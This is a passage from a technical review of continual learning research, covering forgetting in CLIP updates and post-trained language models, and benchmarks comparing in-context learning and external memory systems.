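Some updates fall between yearly retraining and the correction of single facts, as when a model needs to learn a new subject such as medical images or rare animals. Roth, Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining*, compare these to minor version updates in software. They applied 20 such updates to CLIP, using data from 41 datasets, and measured zero-shot accuracy on 22 others. Every method they compared had the same compute budget, adjusted for memory use. By default, each update mixed equal parts of new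 data, data from earlier updates and general image-text pairs of the kind used in pre-training.

Full fine-tuning of ViT-B/16 raised accuracy on the 41 datasets by about 9 points and lowered zero-shot accuracy on the other datasets by about 3. LoRA lost less but also learned less. The best compromise was to fine-tune all the weights and then average them with those from before the update, with the earlier weights making up 85 to 95% of the average. This raised zero-shot accuracy during the first few updates and left it slightly higher at the end, though the model learned somewhat less than with fine-tuning alone. Averaging also made extra compute more useful. Without it, longer training improved accuracy on the new subjects but reduced it disproportionately on the old ones.

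Larger models also did better, though results did not improve steadily with size. A model with 428 million parameters gained 9.4 points on the new datasets and 0.8 on the others. One with 986 million gained 10.1 on the new datasets but lost 1.5 on the others, and one with 1.4 billion gained 9.8 and lost almost nothing.

In Roth and colleagues' experiments, replaying data from earlier updates mattered more than replaying general pairs. Leaving out the earlier data lowered accuracy by 14 points on the 41 datasets and by 2.5 on the held-out ones. Reducing the general pairs from a third to 5% of the mixture lowered zero-shot accuracy by only 0.3 points and improved learning by 2.2. The best mixture was 90% data from earlier updates and 10% new data, with no general pairs. This is encouraging for people who update a model whose pre-training data are private. On MTIL, by contrast, iCaRL's stored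 examples protected zero-shot accuracy only weakly, probably because the first few MTIL tasks cover far fewer subjects than the 41 datasets.

With this much replay, the order of updates mostly affected the intermediate models. Four ways of ordering the concepts, including easy to hard and rare to common, ended within 1.5 points of each other on both measures. Introducing whole datasets one after another gave a final zero-shot accuracy as low as 62.8%, compared with 64.4% for concepts in random order.

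CLIP multiplies its similarities by a constant. When Roth and colleagues started the updates with this constant at 10 instead of 100, zero-shot accuracy fell by about 20%.

The three studies disagree about learning rates. Garg and colleagues got the best results by returning to the same peak rate for every yearly update. In *TiC-LM*, the best fixed peak for monthly updates was one-thirtieth of the peak in initial training, and lowering it further over time reduced forgetting but made the model somewhat worse on new text. Roth and colleagues also recommend lowering the peak from one update to the next, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the total number of training steps so far, so that it halves when that total quadruples. In their tests, this preserved much more zero-shot accuracy with little loss of new learning.

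The size of the updates may explain the difference. A yearly update that replays all the old data resembles continued pre-training, while a small monthly one can easily pull the model towards a narrow sample. Korte and colleagues tested the effect of step size by training a small network to imitate another network whose weights shifted gradually, keeping total compute fixed. With smaller steps, the trained network did worse on the periods least like the final one and better on those most like it. Forgetting measured over yearly steps is therefore not directly comparable with forgetting measured over monthly ones.

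### Released models before and after post-training

Developers usually train a language model further after pre-training to make it follow instructions, write code or reason at length. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* uses 12 benchmarks to compare models before and after such training, across almost 30 pairs that include Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models.

It counts changes on individual questions, because averages can hide them. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training, but 10 answers have gone from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The average is unchanged, although the model may have forgotten up to 10 facts. Some of the changes will be luck, so the paper subtracts the number expected from guessing. If accuracy is a before training and a′ after it, and each question has k options, that share is

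(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − a′)

The first factor estimates how many of the original answers were lucky guesses, and the second estimates how often the later answer is wrong. With four options, the example gives 0.4/3 × 0.4, or 5.3 questions in 100, which leaves 4.7 as genuine forgetting. The formula assumes that a model without the answer picks evenly among the options. The models also sampled their answers at random, so running the same model twice would be another useful control.

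The released models forgot far less than the continual-learning literature had led the researchers to expect. Instruction training caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly on questions about culture and general knowledge, and clearly improved performance in mathematics. Training a base model to reason caused similar forgetting and larger gains. Supervised fine-tuning and RL gave similar patterns here, unlike in the controlled comparisons, but these models differ in many ways besides the training method.

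Training on narrower data caused more forgetting. OpenCodeReasoner, trained on programming problems, forgot a lot across subjects, while the OpenThinker models, trained on a broader mixture, forgot less and gained more. Some of the apparent loss again came from the format of the answers, because coding models put their answers inside program code or replied with a number when the question asked for a letter.

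Unlike constructed sequences, these comparisons cover training that developers actually use. But developers are unlikely to release a model that has obviously lost a lot of ability, so the sample probably understates how much damage post-training can do before anyone corrects it.

Averaging weights worked well for Roth and colleagues but was unreliable here. Mixing in even a little of the base model lowered the performance of Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenThinker3, and only the older OpenThinker model improved slightly. Roth and colleagues averaged after every small update, when the two sets of weights were still close. The released models had moved much further from their base models, and averaging two distant sets of weights can produce a poor model even if both original models perform well.

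### Leaving the weights fixed

Another way to keep a language model current is to put new information in its input instead of changing its weights. The model can then use the information without further training, an ability called in-context learning. When the information is too long for the input, an external memory can store it and supply the relevant parts. Neither method can erase anything from the weights.

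*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such systems learn from experience. In one of its six tasks, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The model may run up to 15 queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the model has learned is no longer correct.

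To separate learning from general ability, they ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

A system that improves from 40 to 55 out of 100 has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The table shows the average percentage gain over the six tasks. "Full history" means keeping the whole record of earlier work in the input. "Notepad" means the model writes its own notes and sees only those.

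| Model | Full history | Notepad | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 | Claude Code 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 | Mem0 20.2, Codex 14.6, ACE 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 | – |

Plain in-context learning had the highest gain overall, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that it outperforms systems dedicated to managing memory. With GPT-5.4, ACE, which maintains a list of lessons from earlier work, cost over three times as much as plain in-context learning and gained less than half as much. But Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories, matched plain in-context learning on both gain and cost, and the notepad did slightly better with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The margins of error range from 3 to 9 points, so only the larger differences are meaningful.

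The design also favours full history because each task has at most 90 problems, so a model can usually keep most or all of its record in view. Memory systems are meant for work that goes on for months, when a model can no longer do this. However, *SCLATE* (2026) offers some independent support. It compared ten configurations on ten models and found that adding a memory system did not reliably improve on the memory already built into an agent's software.

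External memory has problems similar to those that continual learning tries to solve. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that as a store grows, the system retrieves more irrelevant material, and old lessons can mislead it when the tasks change. Asawa and colleagues saw this happen when models kept relying on early mistaken beliefs about the database even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. When conditions in a task changed, GPT-5.4 with full history had almost no advantage over a copy with no experience on the first new problem.

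### When the weights still have to change

In-context learning depends on abilities that the model already has. On one of the six tasks, forecasting from disease studies, no system learned much, although experts had confirmed that the records contained a usable pattern. CLIP can take in even less new information, since its input for a task is only a list of class names.

Training can also improve how well a model uses a memory. *SCLATE* describes training Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, while it worked with several memory systems. After training, its solve rate on a standard set of programming problems rose by 16.7 percentage points, while it read 6.8 times fewer lines of files and wrote more informative notes. Its accuracy also rose by up to 11.8 points on a memory benchmark that was not part of the training.

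A model also has to process information in its input every time it uses that information, whereas it has to train on it only once. Kanan and colleagues therefore favour a combination in which the model learns quickly in context and developers periodically distil what it has learned into the weights. This would make weight updates less frequent, but each one could still cause forgetting.

Checking for that forgetting is expensive. The seminar's participants noted that testing a large model can cost more than fine-tuning it, and that even full benchmarks cover only a small part of what it can do. They suggested smaller test sets that still span many abilities, and methods that infer forgetting from changes in the weights or features. The second idea has weak support so far, since *RL's Razor* found that changes in weights and changes in features both predicted forgetting poorly. Developers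 also can't assume that a small update is safe. Kanan and colleagues include a talk by Joost van de Weijer, whose team found catastrophic forgetting in image generators after updates that needed only small changes to the weights.
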